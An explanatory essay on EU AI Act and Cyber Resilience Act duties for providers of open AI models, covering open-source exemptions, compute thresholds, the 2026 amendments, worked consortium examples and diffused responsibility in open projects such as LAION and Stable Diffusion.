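The EU AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider. The provider is the person or body that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Releasing a model for free can count as putting it on the market if the release is part of a commercial activity. A website that hosts a model uploaded by someone else does not become its provider.

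Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the provider of a model built by several organisations is usually the consortium's coordinator, but may be the consortium itself, depending on the circumstances. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Regulators will probably find a coordinator easier to deal with than a grant consortium, which is not a legal person.

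Open-source providers escape some duties, but only if their model does not pose what the Act calls systemic risk:

| Duty | Closed model | Qualifying open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
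| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, and must let people use, change and share the model for free. The provider may sell optional support. A licence does not qualify if it charges businesses while letting academics use the model for free, or if it requires large companies to seek special permission, as Meta's does for Llama.

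Apache 2.0 clearly meets the licence condition. It is less clear whether responsible-use licences do. The Commission says a licence must generally allow use for any purpose, but it accepts proportionate limits on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights. BigCode's ban on malware probably fits this exception. BigScience's ban on medical advice might be too broad, since some medical uses carry little risk.

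BLOOM could test both issues. By a common estimate, training it took about 4 × 10²³ calculations, which is above the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a sign of a general-purpose model. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, which is five years after BLOOM's volunteers finished. Hugging Face coordinated the BigScience workshop, so under the usual rule it would be the provider. Hugging Face could argue that the workshop itself was the provider, or that a research release was not a commercial activity.

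Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### A coordinator, a computing centre and a university

Suppose a research institute coordinates a project to build an open language model. A university collects the text, and a public computing centre lends its chips. Training takes 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, and the institute publishes the weights in its own name under an Apache 2.0 licence.

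The institute would usually be the provider if the release was part of a commercial activity. It would not need to prepare technical documentation for regulators, but it would need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The university knows where the text came from, so their contract should require it to give the institute a full record of the sources. If the university failed to do so, the Commission could still hold the institute responsible.

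The computing centre would probably have no provider duties, because it only supplied a service. That could change if it published the model under its own name.

A year later, the university trains the model further on medical texts. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change is significant, and its rough test is whether the extra training used more than a third of the original computation. For this model, a third is 10²⁴ calculations. If the university used 5 × 10²³, it would normally not become a new provider. If it used 1.2 × 10²⁴, it would probably become the provider of the new model, but its duties would cover only its own changes.

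If the original training had taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, the institute would lose the open-source exemption, because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. The institute would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it would do so, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. It would also have to protect the model and the equipment it runs on, which would require the computing centre's help.

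The institute could try to persuade the Commission that the model lacked the most advanced capabilities, but its duties would continue in the meantime. It could not escape them by promising safeguards, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as proof that a model poses no systemic risk.

EUROPA, the consortium led by Domyn, may face these heavier duties. A model with 400 billion parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 4 trillion word fragments if it used every parameter for each fragment. Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time, which reduces the computing needed. Project Tapestry could also lose the exemption if it grows. The Alliance's American charity could release a qualifying model below the threshold in Europe without appointing a representative there.

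### The 2026 changes to the AI Act

The Act distinguishes AI systems from models. A system is something people can use, such as a chatbot or an image-making app, and usually contains one or more models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current exemption for systems with open-source licences. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices or the transparency rules.

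The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. High-risk systems in areas the Act lists, such as hiring and education, now have until 2 December 2027 to meet the main requirements, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules generally has until 2 August 2028. Volunteers who publish an open-source hiring tool may therefore have more time to comply, but they are not permanently exempt.

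The amendment also banned systems that create child abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* explains that the ban can also apply to systems without reasonable safeguards against creating such images.

This rule is awkward for open image generators because users can often remove a developer's filter from their own copy. The law requires reasonable safeguards, so a developer doesn't have to make misuse impossible. But the developer must consider misuse it can reasonably foresee, and after Stable Diffusion 1.5 it would be hard to call this kind unforeseeable. A coalition that releases only weights might argue that it has published a model and not a system, but whoever builds an app around the weights couldn't make that argument.

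### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks of foundations

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, sets lighter duties for open-source software stewards. These are legal entities, other than manufacturers, that provide lasting support for open-source software that companies use commercially. The Linux Foundation seems to fit this description through its work on PyTorch and MCP.

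A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy that helps developers build secure software and deal with flaws. It must cooperate with market regulators when they ask about risks. If it takes part in developing the software, it must also report flaws that attackers are already using. Regulators cannot fine a steward for breaking these rules.

Companies that sell products containing the software have much heavier duties. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, from 11 September 2026 they must report flaws that attackers are using, with an early warning within 24 hours. The steward article and most of the law's other rules apply from 11 December 2027. A company that finds a flaw in an open-source component must also tell the people who maintain it and share the code for any fix it has written. This could give maintainers help that they now have to ask for.

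MCP shows why the division of duties may be hard to apply. If the Linux Foundation only provides the protocol's legal home, its reporting duty may be narrow. The maintainers, who work for other organisations, will probably learn of an attack first, but the law doesn't treat individual contributors as stewards.

The Act's effect on models is less clear because it defines software as computer code, and a file of weights is mostly numbers. The program that runs the model fits the definition more easily.

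### Shared scrutiny and diffused responsibility

Open projects have a safety advantage because outsiders can examine them without the owner's permission. Thiel told Hendrix that Stanford could do its study only because the makers of Stable Diffusion had been open about their training data. Other image models might have had the same problem, but nobody outside the companies that made them could check.

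Opening a dataset to inspection doesn't ensure that anyone will inspect it. People in the field had shared anecdotes about illegal images in LAION-5B before Stanford measured the problem. Many had good reason not to look, since searching for such images could itself be a crime. Open inspection worked once an organisation had the skills, the time and partners with legal authority to confirm the findings.

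Meanwhile, each organisation described limits on its own responsibility. LAION pointed out that it distributed only links. Hugging Face said that users were responsible for what they uploaded, although its staff acted on reports. Stability AI said that Runway had released Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each statement was partly true, but if all three were accepted, no one was responsible for checking the images before people trained models on them.

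The EU's voluntary code of practice offers one way to prevent this. Under the code, providers of the most advanced models assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines these responsibilities. A coalition could adopt a simpler version in which the project leader owns the risk, a safety lead monitors it, the board oversees both, and an outside expert checks their work. The safety lead would need the power to delay a release, because otherwise they could only give advice.

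It is uncertain how much difference this would make. Linåker and colleagues interviewed developers about collaboration, motives and governance, so their interviews can't show whether company-led projects release safer models than volunteer groups. AILuminate grades finished models, and a bad grade may reflect a project's small budget or research purpose more than a poor organisational structure.

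A useful comparison would follow similar models from several kinds of organisation and record who could stop each release, what problems testers found, and how long the organisation took to answer reports. Researchers would also need access to closed companies, because otherwise open projects would look worse simply for letting people find their mistakes. For example, Stanford researchers could examine LAION's links directly, but Amazon's figures come from a letter answering a senator's request.
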